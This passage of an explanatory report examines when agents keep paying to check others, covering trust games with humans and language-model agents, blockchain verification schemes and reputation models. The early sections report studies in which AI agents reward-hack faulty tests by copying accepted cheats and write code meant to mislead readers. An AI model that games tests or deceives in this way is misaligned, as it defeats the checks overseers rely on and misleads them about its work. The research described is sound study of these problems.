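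The opportunity to share raised what trustees returned by 26 percentage points of the amount sent, and investors earned about 2.2 tokens more per round. Competition cancelled almost all of the rise in returns. The price of sharing had a much weaker effect on returns, even though it nearly ended sharing. One possible reason is that trustees never found out whether anyone had passed on a report about them. They expected less sharing when the price was higher, but they may have underestimated the drop.

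Hoffmann and colleagues call sharing a second-order public good, and sharing fell quickly as its price rose, which is clear evidence of the free-rider problem. But investors were about 15 percentage points more likely to share after a trustee had cheated them, so they used the system mostly to warn others. They were also about 34 points more likely to share if the others had always shared with them than if the others never had. Three investors who can recognise each other can trade favours in this way, but strangers in a large population can't.

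The investors learned how a trustee behaved by dealing with the trustee, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have paid to find out in advance.

### Language models with a reliable teammate

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) made language models pay to check. Four agents must find a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part. For the other puzzles, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself.

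In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or submit a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the agent that submitted it dies. If nobody submits one, a random agent dies. Each agent starts with four coins, and those that escape score the coins they have left. Checking uses up coins and time, but an agent that trusts a wrong answer can die.

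Three of the agents ran on the model under test. Chen scripted the fourth to be wrong in games chosen in advance. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which the scripted agent was wrong.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
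|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable teammate, the first four models cut their checks by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut them by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut them at all. A single failure in the first game kept checks higher over the next ten games for Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet checked as often as if the failure had never happened.

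Agents also went back to checking after a teammate they had come to trust failed. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong twice, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game over the run and Sonnet 2.9. Opus aimed 53% of its checks at the unreliable teammate when the two failures came in a row, and 37% when they were several games apart.

These models behave like cooperators that inspect only when it is worthwhile. In theory, such cooperators keep defection at a low, steady level. The models checked less when checks were unlikely to find anything and more when something went wrong. But they were responding to the record of one teammate they met repeatedly. An agent that deals with strangers has to estimate how common defectors are in the population, which is harder.

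The experiment also provides little evidence about free riding. The scripted teammate couldn't take advantage of the drop in checks, because Chen had fixed its answers beforehand. All four agents needed the same password, so none stood to gain by misleading the others. A check benefited the whole team, since an agent that reached the same answer publicly endorsed it. An agent might therefore have left the checks to its teammates, but Chen's comparisons measure how models respond to a teammate's record and can't isolate that motive.

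Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to an inspector that never stops checking, and it had the lowest score in every version of the game. With a reliable teammate, it averaged 0.86 coins per game, while GPT-5.1 averaged 3.80. If developers choose models by such scores, they will replace the models that check constantly, much as replicator dynamics replace inspectors. The cost of checking only partly explains Flash's low scores. When the teammate sometimes failed, 99% of Flash's deaths occurred because nobody had submitted a password.

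### Programs that stop reading each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs that could read each other's code as they played. After each match, they gave the model the opponent's program and the results, and it wrote a new program for the next match. There were ten matches of ten rounds each. They measured how much each program's decisions depended on the opponent's code.

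The model's programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. Reading the code was free, so price can't explain the drop. After the first match, the model had seen the opponent's previous program before it wrote its next one, and it built its response into the new program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it moved towards simple programs that react to the opponent's past moves, like tit-for-tat. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly have less need to inspect, whether or not inspection is free.

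Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so cooperatively, or to do so with deception where that helped. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code designed to mislead a reader, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The researchers then used the average scores in replicator dynamics to find out which goals would spread.

The outcome depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and each can take coins that belong to the other, the plain score maximisers took over from every starting mix. None of the three goals corresponds to inspecting or not inspecting, so these results can't show whether inspectors would survive. But they show that letting programs read each other's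 code for free doesn't guarantee that cooperative ones win.

### Seeing a cheat get caught

Inspection can deter would-be defectors only if they expect to be caught, and seeing someone else caught might create that expectation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tests this with AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, a kind of cheating called reward hacking.

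OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record that showed their teammates' submissions and whether each had been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that next saw one of these cheats in the record, 59 (34%) cheated. In a separate experiment, 4 of 68 agents (6%) cheated when the record was empty. Agents that saw a cheat get caught were apparently more likely to cheat than agents that saw no cheat, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

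In another experiment, some agents saw an accepted cheat followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

One likely reason that rejection deterred so little is that the record also showed agents how to cheat, a possibility that Vaid raises. An agent that had never thought of the trick could copy it. A second reason is that honesty brought no reward. In most of the experiments, an automatic check labelled every submission and rejected correct code for failing the faulty test, so a cheat that got caught was no worse off than an honest agent.

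In the donation game, by contrast, a defector loses b when inspectors turn it away. Vaid's results are therefore evidence against deterrence by example but not against deterrence by lost payoff. They also suggest that inspectors should be careful about publishing exactly how a defector operated.

Warnings worked better than rejections. In networks of 256 agents, 30% cheated three rounds after the first cheat appeared if honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings about the faulty test. Timing also mattered, because after a warning 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied an accepted one. Warnings are a public good because every agent that reads one is less likely to cheat. But Vaid planted the honest agents and their warnings cost them nothing, so it is unclear whether agents would post warnings at their own expense.

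Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so an agent like this needs no deterrent.

### The step that no experiment covers

The studies differ in whether checking has a price and whether the agents under scrutiny can change their behaviour in response.

| Study | Does the checker pay? | Can the other side respond? | What the study tests |
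|---|---|---|---|
| Antonioni and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Whether a higher price reduces checks and cooperation |
| Duffy and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Whether a few checks make partners more honest towards everyone |
| Camera and Casari | Yes | Yes | Whether access to records is enough for cooperation |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Only to share results | Yes | Whether people pay to warn others |
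| Chen | Yes | No | Whether AI agents check reliable partners less |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | No | Yes | Which goals spread when programs can read each other |
| Vaid | No | Yes | Whether seeing a cheat rejected deters others |

None of these experiments tests whether defection returns because players stop checking. Testing that would require a game in which checking lowers a player's payoff, partners can cheat, and play continues long after cheating has become rare.

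Antonioni and colleagues came closest to testing this. With their payoffs, a check that costs 4 points is worthwhile for a single meeting only if more than 40% of strangers defect. At that price, some networks ended with only a few defectors, so students there had little reason to keep checking. But the game stopped after 15 periods, too soon to see whether defectors would come back.

The small groups in these experiments also make it hard to apply the results to larger ones. In a market with three investors or a group of four students, each person gets a sizable share of the benefit from their own checks and reports. The free-rider problem should be worse among thousands of strangers, but no experiment here had more than 20 people at a time.

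Chen's game could test the missing step if the scripted teammate were replaced with an agent that profits from a wrong answer whenever nobody checks it. If the other agents still cut their checks by 60% to 85% after a run of honest games, the experiment would show whether the new agent notices and starts to cheat.

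## What happens on blockchains, where participants are supposed to check each other's work?

Blockchains are a better test than the experiments of whether checking dies out, because checkers give up time they could spend earning, there is rarely anything to find, and Bitcoin, the oldest of these systems, has been running since 2009.

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers, called nodes, maintain together without a central authority. New transactions enter it in batches called blocks. On Bitcoin, and on Ethereum until 2022, nodes called miners race to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next block and collects new coins and the block's transaction fees. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the network's computing power. Since anyone can join the race, the other nodes have no reason to trust the winner, and each should recompute the block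 before building on it. On Ethereum this includes rerunning smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. A miner who builds on an invalid block gets no reward, because nodes that check will reject both blocks.

### The verifier's dilemma

Nobody pays miners to check each other's blocks. Checking a new block delays a miner's start on the next one, and since nearly all blocks are valid, the check almost never finds anything. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this the verifier's dilemma and argued that rational miners have good reason to accept blocks without checking them. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016), in *How to verify computation with a rational network*, add that the best choice depends on what other miners do. A miner who skips the check risks building on a block that others will reject, but only if those others check.

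Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, set out the dilemma in three steps. If the rules deter cheating, nobody cheats. If nobody cheats, a verifier does best to report "valid" without looking. And if verifiers do that, the rules no longer deter cheating. They prove that no payment scheme can have a stable outcome in which everyone is always honest, provided that three conditions hold:

- a verifier's report is a plain pass or fail,
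- honest work always passes, and
- checking has a cost.

At best, such a scheme reaches an equilibrium like Alice and Bobble's, in which some cheating and some checking continue forever. The result does not apply to the remedies below, because each breaks one of the first two conditions.

### What an Ethereum miner gained by not checking

In *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020), Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues estimated how much a miner could gain by not checking blocks. They timed about 324,000 real smart-contract transactions on a desktop computer and used the results to simulate ten miners, each with 10% of the computing power. Nine checked every block and one checked none. A new block appeared every 12.42 seconds on average.

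Ethereum limits the size of a block in units of gas, a measure of computation. The limit was 8 million when the study appeared, but Alharby and colleagues also simulated much larger blocks because they expected the limit to rise. The last two columns of the table show how much more or less the miner who skipped checks earned than expected from its 10% share of the computing power.

| Block limit | Time to check a block | All blocks valid | 4% of blocks invalid |
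|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million gas | 0.23 seconds | up to 2% more | about 5% less |
| 128 million gas | 3.18 seconds | about 22% more | 13.6% more |

When all blocks are valid, a miner who skips checking gains slightly less than the share of the block interval that checking takes. With the larger blocks, checking takes about a quarter of the interval, and during that time the miner who skips it has almost no competition. Small miners gain more than large ones because they have more of other people's blocks to check. At the 128 million limit, a miner with 5% of the computing power gained about 24% by skipping, and a miner with 40% gained about 14%.

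For the last column, a special node with 4% of the computing power deliberately produced invalid blocks, which lowered the skipper's earnings by about 7 percentage points with small blocks and 8 with large ones. If the loss is proportional to the number of invalid blocks, skipping becomes unprofitable when about 1% of small blocks or 10% of large blocks are invalid. As with the threshold k/c in the donation game, the more a check costs, the more errors there must be to make it worthwhile.

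Planting invalid blocks deters large miners from skipping checks more than small miners, although small miners have the most to gain by skipping. With small blocks, a miner that skipped checks lost about 24% of its expected earnings if it had 40% of the computing power, but only about 3% if it had 5%. Honest miners also have to check the planted blocks, and Alharby and colleagues doubt that Ethereum would accept the extra work.

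Faster checking helps too. If miners can spread a block's transactions over four processors, and 60% of the transactions can run side by side, the gain from not checking large blocks falls from about 22% to 12%. Miners still gain by skipping the checks as long as all blocks are valid.

These figures are a worst case, since the study assumed that every block was full and contained only smart-contract transactions. Ethereum has since replaced mining with proof of stake, in which nodes put down deposits and take turns proposing blocks. Alharby and colleagues expected such a change to make the dilemma worse. Without the mining puzzle, checking makes up more of a node's work, and a node that spends too long on it may miss its turn to propose.

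### The Bitcoin fork of July 2015

Checking a Bitcoin block takes little computing, yet in 2015 miners with about half of the network's mining power were building on blocks without fully checking them. According to a message on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist, they did this because miners often receive a block's short header some seconds before the block itself, and mining margins were so thin that even this head start mattered.

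That summer, Bitcoin was introducing a stricter rule for transaction signatures. Miners who had announced that they would enforce the rule were to start rejecting old-format blocks once they had produced 950 of the last 1,000 blocks. The network reached this point early on 4 July. Shortly afterwards, a small miner that hadn't upgraded produced an old-format block. Several large miners who had promised to enforce the rule built on that block anyway.

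The invalid chain grew to six blocks in an hour and forty minutes. Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists one block from the small miner BTC Nuggets, which came first, four from F2Pool and one from AntPool. The last five contained only the miners' own rewards, as one would expect from miners who had not read the previous block and so couldn't tell which transactions it already contained. A second invalid chain, of three blocks, followed on the evening of 5 July.

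Large miners lost more than $50,000 of income. Nobody managed to spend the same coins twice during the first fork, but the miners' negligence also harmed others. Lightweight wallets, which rely on miners to check blocks, briefly showed payments as confirmed when they weren't. Their users needed to wait for 30 more blocks than usual, or about five hours, before they could rely on a payment.

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, describe the episode as an example of the verifier's dilemma. It shows that checking can decline in a real system without anyone noticing until an error arrives. But the error came from outdated software, and there is no sign that anyone was trying to exploit the lack of checks. The other half of the mining power was still checking, and its valid chain soon overtook the invalid one. Zhao and colleagues mention an attack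 that other researchers proposed in 2023, which would deliberately use the verifier's dilemma to spend bitcoins twice.

### Planting errors and rewarding whoever finds them

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a system that lets Ethereum users pay strangers to run computations too large for the blockchain itself. Someone has to check the strangers' answers. Paying verifiers a fee for each check doesn't work, because they can collect the fee without checking. Rewarding them for finding errors also fails if they don't expect any. Truebit therefore offers a reward for finding errors and makes sure that there are some to find.

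1. A customer posts a task and pays for it. A lottery picks a solver, who has put down a deposit and prepares both a correct and a wrong answer.
2. A random draw that verifiers can't foresee decides which answer the solver must publish. On average, the solver has to publish the wrong one in one task out of a thousand.
3. Anyone who has put down a deposit can check the answer and challenge it. A verifier who catches a planted error wins a jackpot.
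4. If a verifier challenges an answer that the solver maintains is correct, the two play a game that narrows their disagreement to a single step of the computation. If they compare notes at ten points in each round, a computation of a million steps takes six rounds. Ethereum's nodes then run the disputed step themselves, and the loser pays.

The jackpot has to cover all the checks that find nothing. If a check costs $1 and the error rate is one in a thousand, the jackpot must be at least $1,000. A jackpot of that size keeps checking worthwhile even when all solvers are honest. In the donation game, inspection is worthwhile only if there are enough real defectors, whereas Truebit's designers set the error rate and can keep it very low as long as the jackpot is large. A verifier who challenges at random, hoping for a jackpot, pays for a false alarm 999 times out of 1,000.

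Customers pay for the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate would have to be between 5 and 50 times the cost of running the task. One attentive verifier is enough to catch an error, but the tax has to be high enough to attract at least one to every task. Verifiers may also want higher pay than solvers for the same work because their pay depends on luck. The system never pays out more than a third of its fund at once, so the size of the fund limits how large a computation it can safely handle.

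A large prize also attracts people who want it without doing the work.

- A solver could publish a wrong answer and challenge it under another name. With a deposit of 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, and an expected jackpot of 1,000, this would earn 990 ether for nothing. The deposit must therefore be larger than the expected jackpot.
- A solver who has to publish a wrong answer could tip off a friend. The rules must give solvers a reason to keep quiet, and also a reason not to pretend that an error was planted when it wasn't.
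- A verifier could challenge the same error under several names to collect several shares. Truebit counters this by cutting the total payout sharply as the number of challenges rises. But this also reduces what honest verifiers can expect when several of them find the error, so the tax has to be higher.

### Proving that one did the work

A second remedy is to pay verifiers for checking and require evidence that they did. *Flow* (Hentschel, Zamski and colleagues, 2019) describes a blockchain where a few powerful machines run all the transactions and many ordinary computers check the results.

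While a machine runs a program, it goes through a series of intermediate states, such as the contents of its processor's registers at every step. Flow derives a secret number from this series. The final result doesn't reveal the secret, and no way of getting it takes less computation than running the whole program. The powerful machine uses the secret to create a signing key and signs its own name with it. A verifier that reruns the program gets the same key and signs its own name. Anyone can then confirm that the two signatures come from the same key, but nobody can work out the key from the signatures or pass off another node's signature as their own. Hentschel and colleagues call this a Specialized Proof of Confidential Knowledge.

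A verifier's pay therefore doesn't depend on whether it finds anything, so checking is worthwhile even if no machine ever makes a mistake, as long as the fee covers the cost of the work. Hentschel and colleagues assume that payments and fines are adequate and don't calculate them.

Verifiers still have to spend computing power. Flow divides each block into up to 1,000 chunks, and each verifier uses a private key to choose a random few to check, so the operator of a dishonest machine can't predict which chunks honest verifiers will check. With 1,000 verifiers of whom two thirds are honest, each has to redo 3.2% of the work to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a million, or 4.2% to keep it below one in a billion. That is little work for a single verifier, but at 4.2% each, the 1,000 verifiers together redo the equivalent of the whole block 42 times.

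The proof shows only that a node knows the secret, not that it did the work. If the powerful machine gives the secret to a friendly verifier, the verifier can approve a result it has never looked at. Hentschel and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against this. Lazy verifiers could also agree that one of them will do each chunk and pass the secret to the others. Hentschel and colleagues rely on more than two thirds of the verifiers being honest to make up for this.

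### Paying verifiers by comparing their reports

Zhao and colleagues study cases where nobody can easily tell whether a verifier's report is true, such as when the work being checked is training an AI model. Their solution borrows from peer prediction, which pays people for information based on how their reports compare with those of others.

The system again plants errors, which the paper calls flags, at a known rate. Verifiers examine the same piece of work independently, and each reports it as valid, as containing a particular flag, or as dishonest. The system pays each verifier according to a table that compares its report with another verifier's, so it doesn't need to establish which report is correct. With more than two verifiers, it compares each report with all the others and averages the payments.

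A simple example shows how this makes checking worthwhile. Suppose a check costs 0.10, one piece of work in ten contains a planted error, and anyone who checks will find it. The first verifier receives the following amounts.

| | Second verifier reports "valid" | Second verifier reports the error |
|---|---|---|
| First verifier reports "valid" | 0.20 | −2.80 |
| First verifier reports the error | −0.20 | 0.20 |

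If the second verifier is honest, a first verifier who checks always agrees with it and earns 0.20, or 0.10 after paying for the check. One who always reports "valid" without looking earns 0.20 nine times out of ten and pays 2.80 once, an average loss of 0.10. One who always reports an error loses 0.16 on average. These payoffs don't depend on real cheating, so checking is profitable even if there is none. Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable tables exist under mild conditions, including when verifiers sometimes miss a flag. The tables also leave enough margin that the incentives still hold if there is a small, unknown rate of real cheating.

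Planting errors less often wastes less of the verifiers' time but requires heavier fines. If the system planted an error in one piece of work in a thousand instead of one in ten, the fine for missing it would have to rise from 2.80 to about 300 to keep the same incentives. Verifiers would need deposits large enough to pay it.

The scheme also depends on the other verifiers being honest. If everyone reports "valid" without looking, the reports always agree, and in the example each verifier earns 0.20 instead of the 0.10 an honest one earns. No single verifier can gain by starting to check, so universal laziness is stable, like universal defection in the donation game. Zhao and colleagues show how to choose the payments so that honesty remains the best choice when a small group colludes or behaves maliciously, but this doesn't help when most verifiers are lazy. They also assume that other parts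 of the blockchain prevent anyone from posing as many verifiers at once. Truebit avoids universal laziness because its jackpot depends on whether an error was planted, not on what other verifiers report.

### Newer schemes and an impossibility result

Many newer systems rely on challengers instead of planted errors. A challenger who exposes a cheat receives part of the cheat's deposit. Optimistic rollups, for example, process transactions away from the main blockchain and accept the results unless someone objects in time. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) asked in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* whether such a scheme can guarantee that, when there is fraud, honest challengers never lose money on average and the cheat always loses a substantial part of its deposit.

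They found that the outcome depends on how many challengers receive a reward. Often only the first one does, and challengers can bid to be first. If the cheat runs the auction, a friend can outbid everyone because the payment stays between them. Honest challengers then never win, and they lose what they spent on detecting the fraud. If an outside party runs the auction, competition raises the price until the winner has nothing left to cover the cost of detection. Paying all successful challengers equally removes the race to be first and makes both goals possible.

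Challengers working with the cheat can still collect some of the reward. If they make up 40% of the challengers and the system pays out the whole deposit, the cheat gets back 40% of it. Lee and colleagues therefore consider destroying part of each deposit.

Lee and colleagues present paying many winners as the design that scales, but by their own formulas, the required deposit still grows with the number of challengers. Suppose 100 challengers each spend $10 on finding a fraud and would spend another $5 on proving it. Paying all of them requires a deposit of at least $1,500. Choosing one winner by a fair random draw requires only $1,005, because the other 99 never have to pay for the proof. But paying everyone works even when the order of challenges is for sale.

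Neither design deals with the verifier's dilemma itself, because the goals of both concern what happens when there is fraud. In Lee and colleagues' payoff tables, a challenger who checks when there is no fraud loses the cost of checking, just as an inspector does in a population without defectors.

The same question now arises for companies that run AI models for others, since a customer can't easily tell whether an answer came from the promised model or a cheaper one. *TAO* (2025) proposes requiring deposits from both the node that runs the model and anyone who challenges its result. It sets the amounts so that challengers profit from exposing fraud but not from frivolous challenges. Such voluntary challengers earn nothing as long as the nodes are honest.

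*EigenAI* (2026) adds random audits, in which a few randomly chosen nodes rerun a published answer even if nobody suspects it, so that there is always some chance of an inspection. Auditors can't confiscate deposits, and small bounties from usage fees may pay for their work. This is close to the first idea that Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected. An auditor could take the bounty and report a match without running anything. Formal disputes follow a stricter procedure. A committee reruns the model inside secure hardware that can certify what it ran, and at least two thirds must agree before the accused node loses its deposit.

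### Checking a result and checking a partner

Checking blocks and inspecting partners have much the same economics, but they differ in several ways because nodes check a finished computation, while an inspector wants to know what its partner will do next.

Anyone can later recompute the right answer to a finished computation, so a node that finds an error can prove it to everyone, and the system can confiscate the culprit's deposit. This is why Truebit needs only one honest verifier per task. Inspectors in the donation game protect only themselves from their current partner, so they must make up a third of the population to deter defection. An inspector's finding is also less certain, because Bobble could change its assistant's code after Alice has tested it, whereas a published block doesn't change.

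A miner has less reason of its own to check than an inspector does. An inspector that turns away a defector saves c regardless of what other agents do, but a miner that builds on an invalid block loses only if others check and reject it. A miner's private reason to check therefore weakens as other miners stop checking. The July 2015 fork cost the careless miners money because about half of the network was still checking.

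The remedies also differ in how well they would work for inspection. The equivalent of planting errors would be planting defectors. A marketplace for programs could send out decoys that defect, reward agents that detect them and compensate those that don't. This would have the same effect as the steady inflow of defectors that stabilised the three-strategy model, but without victims. Flow's proofs could work where inspecting means running a partner's program, because the run produces intermediate states from which to derive a secret. They would not work for an agent that asks around about a stranger's past, because there is no such computation to prove. Comparing reports requires several agents to examine the same partner, and in the donation game each partner normally has only one inspector at a time.

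## Can agents that skip checks be found out and excluded?

The blockchain remedies mostly try to make checking profitable. A population could instead penalize agents that skip checking by refusing to deal with them. People do something similar through reputation, and programs that read each other's code may be able to detect directly whether a partner checks.

### Someone has to keep the reputations

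In indirect reciprocity, people help those with a good reputation and earn a good reputation by helping, so a favour to one person can bring a favour from another. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026), people in an influential model by Nowak and Sigmund judged one another only by whether they had helped, regardless of whom. Under that rule, cooperation breaks down once people make mistakes, such as failing to give help they meant to give. Ohtsuki and Iwasa later found eight rules that withstand such errors. Okada (2020) points out in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* that all eight treat refusing help to someone with a bad reputation as good behaviour.

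These models usually assume that reputations update automatically, at no loss to anyone. *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer* (Suzuki and Kimura, 2013) drops that assumption. In its model, an observer watches each meeting and decides whether to give up some payoff to record and spread what happened. An observer's own reputation depends on how it treats its partners and not on whether it reports, so reporting only lowers its payoff. Those who never report always earn the most, whatever the rule for judging people and however large the benefit of cooperation.

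Suzuki and Kimura also simulated populations of 200 over 1,000 generations. When reporting was free, cooperation became more common as helpers gave up less to help and as people met more often. When reporting reduced the reporter's payoff by just 1% of the benefit of a favour, cooperation did not evolve under any of the three rules they tried. The result was the same when the recipient of the help did the reporting.

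Reporters do worse than inspectors, which at least protect themselves, because a report helps only those who meet the same person later.

Suzuki and Kimura added a second observer to watch the first and give it a bad reputation if it didn't report. Cooperation still failed, because agents that did this second job lost out to agents that left it to others. The only exception was when the second observer's work didn't reduce its payoff. They call that case unrealistic, but it is important to the discussion below. They also suggest that reporting might survive if people interact mainly within groups or with neighbours, because reporters would then mostly benefit each other.

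### Collecting the payment first

In Sasaki, Okada and Nakai's model of a shared list of reputations, agents always help, never help, or follow one of two strategies that depend on reputation. Payers help agents of good reputation, refuse the rest and contribute k to the list. Evaders do the same without contributing, so they earn k more than payers and always displace them. Once no payers are left, nobody maintains the list and cooperation collapses.

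Sasaki and colleagues then borrow an idea from pool punishment and collect the payment before anyone helps. At the start of each round, everyone can pay into a central account. Those who pay are labelled "nice" and the rest "nasty". Payers and evaders now help only nice people with a good reputation, so someone who hasn't paid can expect help only from those who help everybody.

In a population of payers, a newcomer who doesn't pay gets no help at all. It then does best to give none either, which leaves it with 0. If e is the probability that an intended favour fails, a fraction 1/(1 + e) of payers are in good standing at any time, and a payer earns (1 − e)(b − c)/(1 + e) − k. The payers' regime is therefore stable if

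(1 − e)(b − c)/(1 + e) > k.

With b = 1.5, c = 1 and e = 1%, the left side is 0.49. Sasaki and colleagues set k at 0.3, so payers earn 0.19 each. About 61.5% of all possible starting mixtures of the four strategies lead to a population of payers. The model's payoff formulas imply that the rest lead to a population of defectors and evaders who help nobody. These values make it hard for payers to spread, since k uses up most of the gain from cooperation. With b = 3, c = 1 and k = 0.1, payers could spread among defectors once they made up about 5% of the population.

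Prepayment succeeds where the second observer failed because seeing who has paid is free. The account records payments as they arrive, and the model assumes it makes no errors. Refusing non-payers is also free, and it saves the refuser c. This is a form of the exception that Suzuki and Kimura found, and it is fairly realistic for money payments.

Sasaki and colleagues point out that some agents may pay but still help non-payers who have a good reputation. As long as everyone pays, these agents behave exactly like the others, so they can become more common by chance. If they became common enough, evading would carry no penalty and evaders could return. Preliminary results suggest that occasional errors in the payment stage give an advantage to payers who refuse to help non-payers. These errors keep the safeguard in use, as the steady inflow of defectors does in the three-strategy model.

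Prepayment works for a shared list or a paid monitor. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) also considers monitors paid from fees. But no account records whether an agent has inspected its own partners.

### Programs that exploit the trusting

A program's code can reveal how it treats others as well as how it will treat the program reading it. PrudentBot, the stricter program that Barasz and colleagues designed, cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and receives b without cooperating in return. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests.

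PrudentBot needs to test how its partner treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this kind considers only how its partner will treat it, it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. FairBot and CooperateBot are both willing to cooperate with such a program, and they differ only in how they treat a third party.

They wanted to avoid wasting cooperation on CooperateBot, not to enforce inspection. They gave the facetious example of a cold virus, which could mutate and put its host in hospital. Nobody feels obliged to infect their friends to thank the virus for not doing so.

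Even so, such programs would change the incentives. A strict inspector follows PrudentBot's rule, cooperating with other inspectors but defecting on both trusting cooperators and defectors. Suppose for now that one inspection lowers its payoff by 0.1 and reveals both things it needs to know. The table shows payoffs with b = 3 and c = 1 when half the population trusts and the other half inspects.

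| | Half are ordinary inspectors | Half are strict inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Trusting cooperator | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Lone defector | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With strict inspectors, a trusting cooperator earns less than a defector, because neither receives anything from the inspectors and only the trusting cooperator loses c by cooperating. A defector that wants the inspectors' cooperation now has to inspect as well as cooperate, so deterrence mainly protects inspectors.

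If everyone is a strict inspector, each earns 1.9. A newcomer that defects earns 0 and one that trusts everyone loses 1, so neither can invade. Unlike a peer punisher, a strict inspector also gains from punishing, because it saves c each time it exploits a trusting cooperator.

A few strict inspectors can make inspecting worthwhile for others. Ordinary inspectors pass the strict inspectors' test and receive b from each one they meet, while trusting cooperators receive nothing from them. In a population without defectors, ordinary inspectors earn more than trusting cooperators if strict inspectors make up more than k/b of the population, or about one agent in 30.

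### What the second test costs

The regress returns if the second test has its own cost, h. A strict inspector earns c more than an ordinary one whenever it meets a trusting cooperator, but it incurs h at every meeting. It therefore has an advantage only if trusting cooperators make up more than h/c of the population. This condition has the same form as the one for inspecting at all, z > k/c, with trusting cooperators in place of defectors and h in place of k.

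If h is also 0.1, the strategies balance at about 3% strict inspectors, 87% ordinary inspectors and 10% trusting cooperators. Everyone earns 1.9, and a defector would earn 0.3. But the balance is unstable for the same reason as before. The trace of the matrix for small departures from the balance is now the share of strict inspectors times the share of trusting cooperators times (b − c), which is always positive. Each turn of the spiral takes about 68 units of time, compared with 27 in the three-strategy model, and is about 1.25 times as wide as the last, compared with 2.4 times.

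So the population lasts longer, but its swings grow until nearly everyone trusts. A strict inspector then earns 2.8, a trusting cooperator 2.0 and a defector 3.0. Strict inspectors therefore spread, whereas ordinary inspectors, who would earn 1.9, would not. Strict inspectors drive the defectors out if each group starts at one in 10,000 and no ordinary inspectors remain. If each starts at one in a million, the defectors have more time to pull ahead and they take over the whole population.

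A still stricter program could try to solve this by refusing to cooperate with ordinary inspectors, but it would have a worse incentive than PrudentBot. A trusting cooperator keeps cooperating with an agent that exploits it, whereas an ordinary inspector would predict the refusal and defect too. The stricter program would give up b − c, or 2, at every such meeting and gain nothing. Punishing agents that don't inspect is profitable because they can be exploited, but punishing agents that inspect and fail to punish is not.

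If h is zero, strict inspectors never earn less than ordinary ones and earn more whenever a trusting cooperator turns up, so trusting cooperators can't spread for long. Chance can still reduce the number of strict inspectors while there are no trusting cooperators to exploit, but any that remain spread again when trusting cooperators return. Whether exclusion works therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to see whether a partner inspects.

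Agents that skip checking may be very hard for programs that rely on proofs to detect and exclude. To show that FairBot would defect on DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's search for a proof would fail. Ordinary arithmetic can't prove that it is free of contradictions, and a contradiction would let FairBot prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot run this test in a stronger system that also assumes arithmetic is consistent.

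Real programs can search for proofs only up to some length, which changes the difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that such a search fails can be longer than any proof the search covers. They built a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length and worked out its results against 14 programs, including itself. Whether short proofs of failure exist is an open question. If they do, PrudentBot cooperates with its copy and three others, and if they don't, it cooperates with none of the 14.

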